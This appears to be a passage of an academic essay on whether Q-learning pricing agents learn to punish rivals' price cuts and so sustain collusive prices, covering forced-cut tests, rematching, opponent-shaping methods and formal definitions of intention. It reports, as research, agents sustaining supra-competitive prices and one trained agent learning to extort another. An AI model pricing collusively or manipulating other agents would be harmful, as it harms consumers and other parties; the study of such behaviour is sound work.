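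Win-stay, lose-shift resembles Abreu's scheme in outline. It prescribes one joint period of low prices, repeats it if either firm fails to take part, and then restores high prices. But the punishment price is the competitive price, so the punisher gives up no current profit. This is partly because den Boer and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with only two prices. The low price always earns more in the current period, so an agent can't punish at its own expense. Their example therefore couldn't have produced evidence of costly retaliation, even if Q-learning agents were good at learning it.

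The low period does hurt both firms in one sense. If they could agree to forget the cut and return to high prices at once, each would be better off by 6.75 − 6.6354 = 0.1146. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that threats are implausible when carrying them out also harms the punisher, because the players may renegotiate after a defection. Pricing agents cannot renegotiate. An agent that forgives alone earns 0.1180, and its table has no entry for both firms forgiving together, because it can vary only its own price.

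### What the averages with 15 prices suggest

With 15 prices to choose from, an agent can give up profit to punish its rival by charging less than the price that would earn the most against the rival's next price. Calvano and colleagues compare what they found to Abreu's stick and carrot, but note that the first punishment is milder than it could be, with prices staying well above the competitive level, and that prices return gradually rather than jump back.

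Their price grid also limits how severe a joint stick can be. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues study floors on firms' losses, such as a legal minimum price, and the lowest price on the grid acts as one. That price is 1.43, well above the unit cost of 1. If both agents charged it, each would earn 0.2035. An agent that moved up one step on its own would earn 0.2040, so by taking part in the punishment at the lowest price it gives up only 0.0005 in profit.

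A single agent could still sacrifice more by pricing far below its rival, so the prices after a forced cut matter. Among pairs that had settled at 1.78, the agent that had not cut charged about 1.55 on average in the period after the cut. The agent that had been forced to cut charged between 1.55 and 1.58, depending on how deep the cut had been. Under the market's demand formula, the most profitable reply to those prices for that one period is about 1.51, or 1.52 if the rival charges 1.58.

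The average retaliator thus charges roughly one grid step more than the best one-period reply, whereas a punishment that sacrificed profit would be priced below that reply. Against a rival at 1.55, the best reply earns 0.256, only 0.002 more than matching the rival's price, so retaliation earns nearly all the profit available in that period. If later profit affects the choice at all, it seems to raise the price slightly.

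A defender of costly punishment might object, with some justification, that this result deserves little weight. The average covers only about 50 of the 1,000 sessions, because just over a quarter of the pairs settled on a common price and about a fifth of those settled at 1.78. Calvano and colleagues also report considerable variation between sessions in the first periods after the cut. The average could look the same if some agents priced far below the best reply to their own rival and others far above it. A low price that happens to be the best reply for the period may also bring a later gain, like the 0.1089 in the two-price market. Settling the question would require splitting the entries in each agent's table against the particular rival it trained with.

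### The rival's next price and the rival's learned policy

The later gains discussed so far all arise because the agent's price becomes part of the state that the rival looks up, which changes what the rival charges next. If the rival is still learning, the agent's price also determines the profit that the rival uses to update its own table, and enough of these updates may change the rival's rule. People who talk about teaching a competitor a lesson usually mean this second effect.

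Any one act of retaliation has a very small effect on the rival. Suppose that both agents follow win-stay, lose-shift, the rival cuts its price, and the agent fails to retaliate because it picks the high price at random. The rival, still charging the low price, earns 0.3679 instead of 0.2229. With α = 0.15, its entry for a low price after its own cut rises from 6.6354 to 6.6408. The next time the rival cuts from two high prices, this adds about 0.0008 to its entry for cutting. That entry would have to rise by 0.0785 before the rival began to undercut by choice rather than at random, so one missed punishment provides about a hundredth of the required increase.

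Nothing in the agent's own update corresponds to the 0.0008. The agent observes last period's prices, and two rivals with quite different tables can produce the same pair of prices. If the rival's rule eventually changes, the agent's profits change with it, but the updates then raise or lower the values of whatever prices the agent is charging by that time.

Even if the agent could trace the benefit, discounting would shrink it. By period 40,000 of den Boer and colleagues' simulations, a rival that has settled on high prices cuts by accident about once in 109 periods. At δ = 0.95, a profit 109 periods away counts for less than half a percent of its value. An agent with these settings would have very little reason to teach its rival not to cut by accident, although preventing a lasting change in the rival's rule could still be worth a lot.

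### Agents that compute their effect on a rival's learning

Some learning programs do include the second effect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, begin with what they call a naive learner, which adjusts its own policy to raise its return and treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns. The naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). Their alternative, LOLA, tries to increase

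V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the next change the opponent will make to its policy if it is a naive learner, and η is its learning rate. Because V₂ also depends on θ₁, the agent can alter the direction in which the opponent learns. LOLA therefore adds a term to the usual update. This term multiplies the sensitivity of the agent's return to the opponent's policy by the sensitivity of the opponent's learning step to the agent's policy.

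*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) puts this in a more general form by dividing the effect of an agent's policy on its return into a direct term and a shaping term, which acts by changing the opponent's internal state. In LOLA that state is the opponent's policy parameters, and in the paper's own method it is what the opponent believes about the agent's hidden role in a game. For a pricing agent, it would be the rival's value table, and the Q-learning update contains no shaping term for it. The 0.1089 comes from a rival that follows an unchanged rule, so it belongs to the direct term.

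*AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the word "myopically" for ordinary training that ignores an agent's influence on how others will learn. This sense is unrelated to the discount factor, so a pricing agent with δ = 0.95 is still myopic even though it gives plenty of weight to future profit.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and 81 percent of the time played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In a separate test against a naive learner, a LOLA agent got −1.28 and its opponent −1.54.

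Tit-for-tat responds to a defection with a defection, just as the pricing tables respond to a price cut with a low price, so a frozen LOLA policy might look no more calculating than a frozen value table. They differ in how they were trained, because LOLA computed its effect on the opponent's learning and the pricing program didn't. Rules with retaliation can also arise without that computation. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners did poorly, but den Boer and colleagues' two-price agents are naive in the same sense, and many of them still reached win-stay, lose-shift.

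The original LOLA needs the opponent's payoffs, its learning rule, and its policy parameters or an estimate of them. Later methods need less information. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) gave agents long observation histories, which contain traces of how the other agents are learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) made no built-in assumptions about the other agent's learning rule. Their agents read the full history of a 100-round game and played half their training games against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed rules. They weren't told which opponent they faced, so they learned to work it out and adapt during the game.

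An agent that adapts within a game can be manipulated within it. When Weis and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it, steering it towards cooperation while taking the larger share of the rewards. Two extorting agents trained against each other then moved towards mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the full set-up also appeared with a standard model-free method. A model-free agent can therefore learn to influence how another agent adapts, provided that the adaptation happens within the history the learner can see and affects rewards the learner is trained to count. A value table whose rows each show a single period of prices does not meet the first condition.

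The most recent work in this line, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, gives the sharpest contrast with a frozen table. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce the agent's learning rule instead of writing the rule by hand. They rewarded the network for what the agent earned over a series of matches in which the opponent might also be learning. When deployed, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and experience. By the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, the rule had led a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9 percent of rounds, while the agent cooperated in 16.4 percent.

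Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with the agent's final policy fixed from the start. The naive learner now cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. The agent had influenced its opponent by changing its policy as the opponent learned, and the final policy alone could not reproduce that effect. In a more complex coin-collecting game, however, the learned rule differed little from ordinary learning and showed no sign of shaping.

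Freezing a win-stay, lose-shift table does not change its influence on the rival's next price, because that influence comes from a fixed response to last period's prices. A new rival that was still learning would also find that price cuts against the frozen table led to low profits, and might stop making them. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier method, the Good Shepherd, that optimises a fixed policy to shape learners in this way. That policy is selected for its effect on the learner, whereas the pricing table's effect would be a side effect of entries that record only what the rival charged next and what the agent earned.

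## What tests on frozen tables show

A frozen table gives a price for every state, so researchers can run it against any rival and calculate where each price leads. This lets them check whether trained tables work as rules for enforcing high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take their standard from game theory, where a punishment scheme prescribes certain prices and responds when a firm departs from them, making the departure unprofitable. The forced price cut test checks only one kind of departure, a cut that lasts a single period.

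### A pair that passes the test but is no equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues use a small counterexample to show that passing a test can mean little. In their market with two prices, they write each rule as four letters, with C for the high price and D for the low one. The letters give, in order, the agent's price after both priced high, only the rival priced low, only the agent priced low, and both priced low. Win-stay, lose-shift is CDDC.

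Suppose agent A follows CCDC and agent B follows CDCC, so both charge the low price only after A alone has cut its price. Both have been pricing high when an experimenter forces A to cut for one period.

| Period | A's price | B's price | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | high | 0.3375 |
| 1 | low (forced) | high | 0.3679 |
| 2 | low | low | 0.2229 |
| 3 | high | high | 0.3375 |

In period 2, both rules prescribe the low price because A alone cut in period 1. In period 3, both prescribe the high price because both agents priced low in period 2. A gained 0.0304 and then lost 0.1146, so the cut was unprofitable at any δ above 0.2653. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents would have produced the same prices and profits.

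The pair is still not an equilibrium, because A never responds to a cut by B. B prices high only because its rule prescribes a high price. It could earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, or 9 percent more, by undercutting in every period.

Forcing B to cut would have exposed the problem. A would have kept its price high, and B would have returned to the high price and kept the extra 0.0304. With only two prices, testing both agents this way is enough. If each agent answers a lone cut with a low price, an agent that undercuts earns at most 0.2229 in the next period. At δ = 0.95, those two periods are worth 0.3679 + 0.95 × 0.2229 = 0.58, compared with 0.66 for staying high, so no plan of repeated cuts can raise profit. With 15 prices this reasoning fails, because an agent can follow up a cut in many ways and the rival's next price depends on which one it chooses.

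Den Boer and colleagues also object that Calvano and colleagues report averages, which might hide many sessions with a different price pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso largely settle this by counting how many pairs show the pattern. They trained 1,024 pairs in the standard market for 2 million periods each, restarting play from random prices every 10,000 periods, and then froze the tables. When they forced one agent to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and both agents returned to their earlier prices or price cycle in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. On average, it raised the agent's profit by 0.035 at first and then reduced its discounted profit by 0.208. The pattern that Calvano and colleagues describe is therefore common, and the disagreement is about what produces it.

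### Price rises also set off price wars

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that aggressive price wars follow price rises as well as price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same when they made one agent charge the monopoly price for a single period. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other agent lowered its price, typically from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as they do after a cut. If the low prices exist to stop undercutting, one might expect agents to respond differently when a rival raises its price.

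A cartel has no reason to discourage an agent from raising its price from 1.78 to 1.93. By the market's demand formula, an agent that does this alone reduces its own profit for the period from 0.32 to 0.26 and raises its rival's to about 0.40. The rival still responds with a price war that lowers both agents' profits.

Calvano and colleagues reply that grim trigger also responds to a price rise with low prices. So does win-stay, lose-shift, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a rule may punish any departure from the agreed prices. A rule that also punishes price rises can still deter price cuts. Once both agents have such rules, each has a good reason to follow its own, because an agent that stayed at 1.78 while the other dropped to 1.51 would lose about 45 percent of its sales.

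The reply preserves the claim that the tables enforce something, but it is less clear that they enforce high prices. Epivent and Lambin report that agents can also settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalise departures from those. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that this happened when the available prices extended further below the competitive level, and that the agents then punished price increases towards that level. Epivent and Lambin note that game theory allows such equilibria, but a firm would hardly choose to defend a price that leaves it worse off than ordinary competition. The agents seem to defend whatever prices they happened to settle on, which in the standard market are usually high.

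### Unfamiliar opponents and hand-built rules

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next tested whether an opponent's threat of punishment would deter trained agents from undercutting. They matched each of their 2,048 agents with a scripted opponent that followed grim trigger. Play started at a cooperative price, so the agent could avoid punishment by keeping its price up. But 1,577 agents (77 percent) undercut the opponent within four periods, and the opponent priced low from then on.

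This is good evidence that the agents do not recognise a punisher when they meet one, but weaker evidence about whether they punish. A frozen table can't learn what a new opponent will do, and its high price is tied to the pair of prices it settled on in training. If play starts at any other pair, the agent uses a row of the table that normally leads to low prices, and it undercuts an opponent who has done nothing wrong. This problem disappears when there are only two prices. A win-stay, lose-shift agent that starts against grim trigger with both prices high stays there forever, although it understands the threat no better than the other agents do.

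The same limitation affects a broader test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, which used nine scripted opponents. Their price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The agents averaged 0.67 with their training partners and 0.155 with the scripted opponents. Even against an opponent that always charged the monopoly price, the average was only 0.22.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also held each agent's own last price at the settled level, varied the rival's last price, and compared the agent's responses with the most profitable one-period reply to each rival price. That reply rises smoothly with the rival's price, but the learned responses followed it only loosely, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. They conclude that the tables contain no best-reply logic away from the settled prices.

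However, the comparison is not a fair test of punishment. A rule like win-stay, lose-shift charges a high price when the rival has matched its price and a low price otherwise, so its responses do not rise smoothly with the rival's price either. Whether a reply is profitable also depends on the price the rival charges next, which can be quite different from its last one.

The table is large enough to hold a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by filling in two tables of the same size by hand. The first charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and the cooperative price otherwise. The second follows the same rule but also charges the competitive price whenever its own last price was competitive, so its own price records that the rival once cheated. Against a rival that undercut for five periods and then stopped, the first table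 punished for exactly five periods and the second never stopped punishing.

These hand-built tables divide into clean bands of high and low prices, while the learned ones look like scattered noise, so training clearly did not produce the rule that an economist would write down. The learned tables still made a price cut unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

### What a planned deviation would earn

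In the forced price cut test, the agent goes back to its own table after one period. A firm that wanted to exploit its rival would plan its later prices too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore held each rival's table fixed and used dynamic programming, which finds the best price in every state by accounting for all the states that price can lead to.

The best plan would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, with a median of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply to their partner, and only one pair had two such agents. Because these agents had trained for a fixed number of periods, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs, without restarts, until they met the original stopping rule. One-period cuts were unprofitable in all five pairs, but the best plan still raised discounted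 profit by 10.4 percent on average.

A price cut that loses money when the agent follows its table afterwards can still be the first step of a profitable plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns 10 per period at the settled prices. If it cuts once and then follows its table, it earns 12, then 8, 8 and 9 before prices recover, so it gains 2 and then loses 5. But suppose that a different price right after the cut would earn 9 and bring the rival straight back to a high price. The agent could then cut again and keep alternating, earning 12 and 9 in turn, or 10.5 on average. The forced price cut test can't detect this plan because the agent always goes back to following its table after the first cut.

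Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think these gains measure something different from the best-reply results of Calvano and colleagues, which seem incompatible with them. Calvano and colleagues reported an average loss of only 0.2 percent on the path of play, and best replies by both agents in about half of the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the 0.2 percent as what an agent could gain by choosing a better price once, at the settled prices, and then following its own table again. Calvano and colleagues report finding the true value of each price by solving a system of linear equations, which supports this reading because the equations are linear only if the agent's later choices are fixed in advance.

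On this reading, the figures are consistent. If no single price change would help in any of the 225 states, then no series of changes could help either. But Calvano and colleagues found the tiny losses only on the path of play. The average loss over all states was 1.8 percent, and a plan that leaves the path can include such improvements in period after period. At δ = 0.95, where the discount weights add up to 20, an average improvement of about 0.5 percent per period would add up to 10.4 percent, and one of about 0.9 percent would add up to 17.5 percent.

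The reading may be wrong, since Calvano and colleagues say the comparison is with best responses and conclude that even a smart opponent could hardly exploit their agents. If it is wrong, the two sets of results conflict, and five pairs trained to the original stopping rule are too few to decide between them.

If the planned gains are real, most pairs do not meet the definition of collusion that Calvano and colleagues adopted from Harrington, because the punishment does not outweigh the gain from the best way of cheating. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not deny that retaliation can help keep prices stable against simple one-period cuts.

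That concession matters because agents in training mostly make one-period cuts. Late in training, when an agent picks at random in 2 percent of periods, it makes two random picks in a row only about once in 2,500 periods. The tables give limited protection against such brief, unplanned cuts, but a rival with a copy of the table and the means to plan against it could get past it.

### Whether a single resting point rules out punishment

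An attractor is the pair or cycle of prices on which two frozen tables end up. In 914 of their 1,024 pairs of tables, or 89 percent, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one attractor, to which all 225 states led. Prices in these pairs return after a cut because they return from every state.

Some of this tendency to return to earlier prices comes from training. Pairs of tables filled with random numbers had 3.4 attractors on average. After a forced price cut, they returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials and took about 14 periods, compared with 99 percent and 5 periods for trained pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the trained pairs' fast and reliable return as a kind of calibration rather than deterrence, because it does not depend on what disturbed the prices.

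Win-stay, lose-shift is a counterexample to this inference. Two agents that follow this rule also have a single attractor, where both prices are high, and would return to it after any disturbance. Yet either agent would lose money by cutting its price, because a period of low prices comes before the return. Grim trigger, the harsher rule, has two attractors, because two high prices and two low prices both last forever once reached.

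Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, make a more general check using a three-price version of the market, for which researchers have listed all 101 equilibria. In 25 of these, play mainly leads to the monopoly price, and each of the 25 has a single attractor reached from all nine states. A punishment scheme that forgives would therefore be expected to have a single attractor. But two firms that always price low also produce one, so a single attractor can't establish punishment either.

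Eschenbaum and Meylahn then examined how play returns to the attractor. They drew each pair of tables as a graph, with an arrow from every state to the next, and counted how many states return through the same intermediate state. In their example of an equilibrium with the monopoly price, all the other states return through the one where both firms price low. Among trained pairs with 15 prices, δ = 0.95 and a profit gain above 80 percent, the most widely shared intermediate state was typically on the return path of 223 of the 224 other states. Across all their pairs at this δ, profits tended to be higher when more states returned through the same intermediate state, with a correlation of 0.73. At δ = 0.1, where agents hardly value later profits, the correlation was close to zero.

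A bottleneck of this size can easily arise by chance, even though it looks like a punishment state through which play must pass after any deviation. Suppose 225 states were connected at random so that all of them eventually led to one resting state. About 37 percent of the time, only one other state would lead directly to the resting state, and all the rest would have to pass through that one. In another 14 percent of cases, a second state would lead directly to the resting state but have nothing leading into it. So in just over half of such random graphs, at least 223 of the 224 other states would share a bottleneck, and the median would be the same as for the trained pairs.

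The correlation with profit could then arise because low-profit pairs have many states that jump straight to the resting prices, which breaks up the bottleneck. The measure leaves out prices by design, so finding out whether the bottleneck punishes anyone requires looking at the prices in it. In the one session for which Calvano and colleagues plot the price movements, every state except the resting one does lead first towards a pair of low prices, and then up. Eschenbaum and Meylahn present the measure only as a screen that could help a competition authority decide where to look more closely.

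### Changing partners

In the tests within trained pairs, each agent faces the rival it trained with. Calvano and colleagues also paired agents from different sessions and let them keep updating their tables without random picks. The average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then rose again as the tables changed. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, with profits somewhat below the old level. When the researchers switched random picks back on, profits returned to the old level.

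Agents cannot recover when updating is switched off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made 2,000 new pairings of frozen agents, and the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The average price was below the competitive price in 7.4 percent of the pairings. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found a similar drop in 500 new pairings, with profits falling from 65 to 14 percent of the possible gain.

The index fell just as far, to 0.138, when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso combined agents from pairs that had settled on the same price, so disagreement about which high price to charge does not explain the drop. Two agents that had each settled at 1.78 with their old partners would stay at 1.78 if they started there, since both tables prescribe it. But from most other states they no longer get back to 1.78, because each table contains only one agent's side of the price sequence that led its old pair there, and the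 two pairs used different sequences.

The quick recovery in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues doesn't show whether any knowledge of how to punish survived from the agents' earlier training. The agents may have kept something useful, or the new pairs may have settled faster just because neither agent was picking prices at random, which made each easier to learn about. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso hold that the agents' policies carry nothing over, but a frozen policy shows only which entry in each row is highest, and the values of all the entries affect what the agent learns next.

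When agents choose between only two prices, a retaliating rule can still work with a new partner. Any two win-stay, lose-shift agents return to high prices within two periods, even if they didn't train together. In the simulations by den Boer and colleagues, 43 percent of individual agents ended up with this rule. If the agents were rematched at random, about 18 percent of the new pairs would consist of two such agents, compared with 41 percent of the original pairs. In the other new pairs, the two agents' rules would often be incompatible. For example, a win-stay, lose-shift agent that meets grim trigger after a cut raises its price alone every second period and loses money each time.

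### A strategy for one partner

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion in this market is a convention kept by a pair and not a strategy that either agent has. This contrast is too sharp, because in game theory how good a strategy is depends on what the other players do. A British driver has a rule of keeping left, even though following it in France would be dangerous. Similarly, a table may contain a strategy that makes price cuts unprofitable for its training partner but is useless against every other agent.

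The rematching results count against the stronger claim that an agent has learned how to punish. A manager who has deterred one competitor from undercutting by matching its price cuts can try the same thing on the next competitor, at whatever price the two reach, because the manager's rule applies to cuts in general. The table only specifies responses to 225 particular pairs of prices, and those responses make sense only in combination with those of one other table.

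Other results suggest that this narrowness comes partly from what the agents observe about the market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe an earlier test in which Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn rematched frozen agents in a version with 20 prices. Agents from sessions that differed only in their random numbers fell back to competitive prices on average. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each agent had adapted to accidental features of its training partner. When they let each agent see only its own last price, high prices survived the change of partner.

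That remedy poses a problem for the strategic view. An agent that sees only its own last price can't tell whether its rival has cut its price, so it can't retaliate. Retaliation therefore could not have been protecting the high prices that carried over best.

Human partners are an even harder test because their strategies vary. When Werner let people play against trained pricing agents, the outcomes differed greatly depending on the strategy each person used.

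### Training with many partners

An agent that meets many rivals during training can't rely on the habits of any one of them. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which works like a market with two prices. A player earns 50 by defecting alone and 12 if only the other defects. If both defect, each earns 25, and if both cooperate, each earns 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version. The learning settings followed those of Calvano and colleagues.

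When the same two agents played one continuous game, they hardly ever learned grim trigger. Those that cooperated mostly used tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, or a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two agents with this last rule alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection, so each defects even when the other has just cooperated and there is nothing to punish.

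Kasberger and colleagues then put ten agents in a group, where they played games of random length and changed partners after every game. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger supported most of the cooperation that arose. Agents cooperated in fewer than 10 percent of rounds unless δ was 0.95 and the payoff from joint cooperation was at least 40.

Fresh starts alone do not explain the change. They do remove grim trigger's main drawback, since a random defection ruins only the current game. But Kasberger and colleagues also had pairs play many separate games with the same partner, and there the earlier rules remained the main source of cooperation. Changing partners probably made those rules less profitable. Against a partner who always defects, a win-stay, lose-shift agent keeps cooperating every second round, so it alternates between earning 12 and 25, an average of 18.5. Grim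 trigger stops cooperating and then earns 25 each round. An agent can rely only on a partner it trained with, not a stranger, to return to cooperation at the right moment.

Kasberger and colleagues caution that the groups of ten also trained for longer, because all ten agents had to settle, and that this may explain some of the difference. If training with more partners caused the difference, an agent that uses a value table can learn a punishment that works on strangers when its training requires one. The agents in the standard pricing experiments faced only one rival in training, so nothing in that training favoured a response that would work on others.

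## Whether the table represents or intends the rival's response

A table that works only with the rival it was trained against may still contain accurate information about that rival. The rival's prices helped produce the entries, and someone who knows the profits can work backwards from the entries to the rival's pricing rule. But the table can record the rival's response without the agent using that record as a representation, let alone intending to bring the response about.

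### Reading the rival's rule from the entries

Once a table has fully adjusted to a fixed rival, each entry equals this period's profit plus 0.95 times the highest entry in the next row. When two win-stay, lose-shift agents compete in the two-price market, row CD applies if the agent priced high last period and its rival priced low. An observer who knows the profit for every pair of prices can calculate what each entry in that row would be for either price the rival might charge now.

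| Agent's price now | Entry in the table | Value if the rival prices low | Value if the rival prices high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.6354 | 0.2229 + 0.95 × 6.7500 = 6.6354 | 0.3679 + 0.95 × 6.6354 = 6.6715 |
| High | 6.4216 | 0.1180 + 0.95 × 6.6354 = 6.4216 | 0.3375 + 0.95 × 6.7500 = 6.7500 |

In the row reached after the rival's cut, the entries fit only a low price by the rival. In row DD, which the agent reaches by retaliating, the entries are 6.7500 for the high price and 6.6715 for the low one, and these fit only a high price by the rival. An observer can therefore tell from the table that the rival follows its cut with a second low price and returns to the high price once the agent has retaliated.

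This works only where the entries are accurate. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, agents late in training mostly visit the states around their settled prices, and entries for other states keep their starting values or are based on only a few samples. In the two-price market the starting values are 5.91 and 4.56, which fit neither price, so an observer would notice a row the agent had never updated. But a row the agent had updated a few times could fit the wrong price by chance.

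Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also kept training at 2 million periods while dividing the same price range into as many as 200 prices. With 200 prices, a table has 40,000 rows and 8 million entries, so at least three quarters of the entries never changed during training. The average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200, with almost no difference between pairs. An index of 0.23 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is what an untrained agent charges in the standard set-up. If these agents started from the standard values, their tables had probably recorded almost nothing about the rival, yet the agents still priced above the competitive level.

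### What the agent does with the information

An observer can work backwards from the table to the rival's response by combining several rows with profits that the table does not contain. The agent never does this, because it has no profit function and compares only the entries within one row.

The table's entries determine what the agent charges, and they would be different if the rival replied differently, so the rival's reply influences the agent's price. But the agent cannot separate that reply from the profits mixed in with it and use it for another purpose, such as recalculating its price after costs rise.

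An agent trained without a model may still have learned one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and rules that never change, and that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent receives a goal along with the state, that the goal may consist of several steps in a fixed order, and that the agent's chance of success is never too far below the best possible.

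To extract the model, Richens and colleagues give the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot both achieve. The one it pursues tells them which it has the better chance of achieving, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability of each transition between states. Let p be the true probability of a transition, n the largest number of steps in a goal, and f the largest fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. The error in the estimate is then at most

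√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)))

For a transition that happens half the time, goals of up to 50 steps and a shortfall of 4 percent, the error comes to about 0.10. A frozen rival's replies are certain, so p would be 0 or 1 and the error would be zero. One could then recover the rival's rule exactly from the choices of an agent that met these conditions.

Richens and colleagues say that fully determining the environment requires knowing the best policy for several goals. A pricing table does not meet this requirement, because it was trained for one goal, discounted profit, and has no input through which it could receive another. The two-price market shows why one goal is not enough. Win-stay, lose-shift is the best reply to a win-stay, lose-shift rival whether that rival picks at random in 1 percent of periods or in 25 percent, so no one could infer the rate from the agent's prices. Always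 charging the low price is best both against a rival that always prices low and against one that always prices high. The table's entries would differ between these cases, but only someone who knew the profits could interpret them.

Other conditions often fail too. A rival that is still learning keeps changing the rules of the environment, and an agent facing a frozen grim trigger can never return from two low prices to two high ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, as a pricing agent does when its rival's table is hidden, but it still concerns only general agents.

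The requirement of near-optimal performance seems less strict in practice. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transitions with a low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals. Those agents still pursued many different goals.

The match between the table's prices and the rival's might itself count as a model of the rival. Conant and Ashby's influential 1970 theorem is supposed to show that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem establishes only that the controller responds in a fixed way to each state, which is also true of a controller that always does the same thing. By that standard, a table that always sets a low price would be a model of its rival.

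Even an agent that satisfied every condition of Richens and colleagues' theorem might not use its model. They say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. They also say they cannot tell what the agent knows.

### Punishment by agents that cannot see their rival

Some agents learn to punish price cuts even when they cannot see each other's prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) trained pairs of agents in which each agent's only input was its own last price. The market had five possible prices and closer substitutes than the standard one. Across 100 simulations, final prices and profits were closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one agent to cut its price, the other kept its price high. The first agent then lowered its price even further before returning to the old level. It earned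 more in the period of the forced cut and less afterwards, which Courthoud calls self-punishment.

Courthoud explains why training does not correct this. After a random cut, the agent follows the table and sets an unprofitably low price, so the state after a cut has a low estimated value. Two random picks in a row are rare late in training, so the agent rarely tries continued undercutting, which would be profitable.

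These tables must contain mistakes. If the rival charges the same price every period, the agent's own last price makes no difference to what it can earn next. Accurate entries would then be the same in every row, and the agent would charge the same price after a cut as before it. Courthoud's next experiment supports this. When one agent started exploring again while the other's table stayed frozen, the exploring agent found a more profitable rule. The same happened in the standard set-up, where agents see both prices, but not when the rival always charged the competitive price.

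The table stores only low values, and nothing in it attributes them to the rival's conduct rather than the agent's own. It is therefore hard to say that the table misrepresents the rival, even though an observer who assumed the entries were accurate might conclude that the rival answers price cuts with low prices.

Courthoud's agents make a second price drop after a forced cut even when no punishment is coming. This also weakens the argument of Calvano and colleagues, who took a similar second drop as evidence that an agent anticipates punishment.

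### Formal definitions of intention

Some researchers define intention without asking what a system's internal states are about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an effect if it would not have acted as it did had the act been unable to influence that effect. Their exact definition concerns sets of outcomes. An agent intends to affect the outcomes in a set O by doing an act if there is a set O′, containing all of O, that meets two conditions:

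- If every outcome in O′ were fixed at the value the act would give it, some alternative act would have at least as high an expected utility as the act itself.
- No smaller set taken from O′ would have this effect.

The modeller chooses which alternatives to consider. An agent intends a particular value of an outcome only if it also regards that value as possible and as no worse than any other value the act might produce.

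Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need sets because people often have more than one sufficient reason. In their example, Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and would plant a bomb to kill either one. If one were certain to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other. Under a test that fixed one death at a time, he would count as intending neither. Fixing both removes his reason to plant the bomb, so he intended both. The second condition excludes side effects that gave him no reason to act.

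Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) keep this structure in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing all of them under an alternative would make that alternative just as good, but guaranteeing only some of them would not. They also limit the guarantee to particular circumstances, again no more than are needed. An agent therefore doesn't intend its rival's high price in a period when a random pick would have produced it anyway. Ward and colleagues point out that the earlier definition can count a lucky outcome as intended even when the agent could not influence it.

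### Applying the definitions to retaliation and restraint

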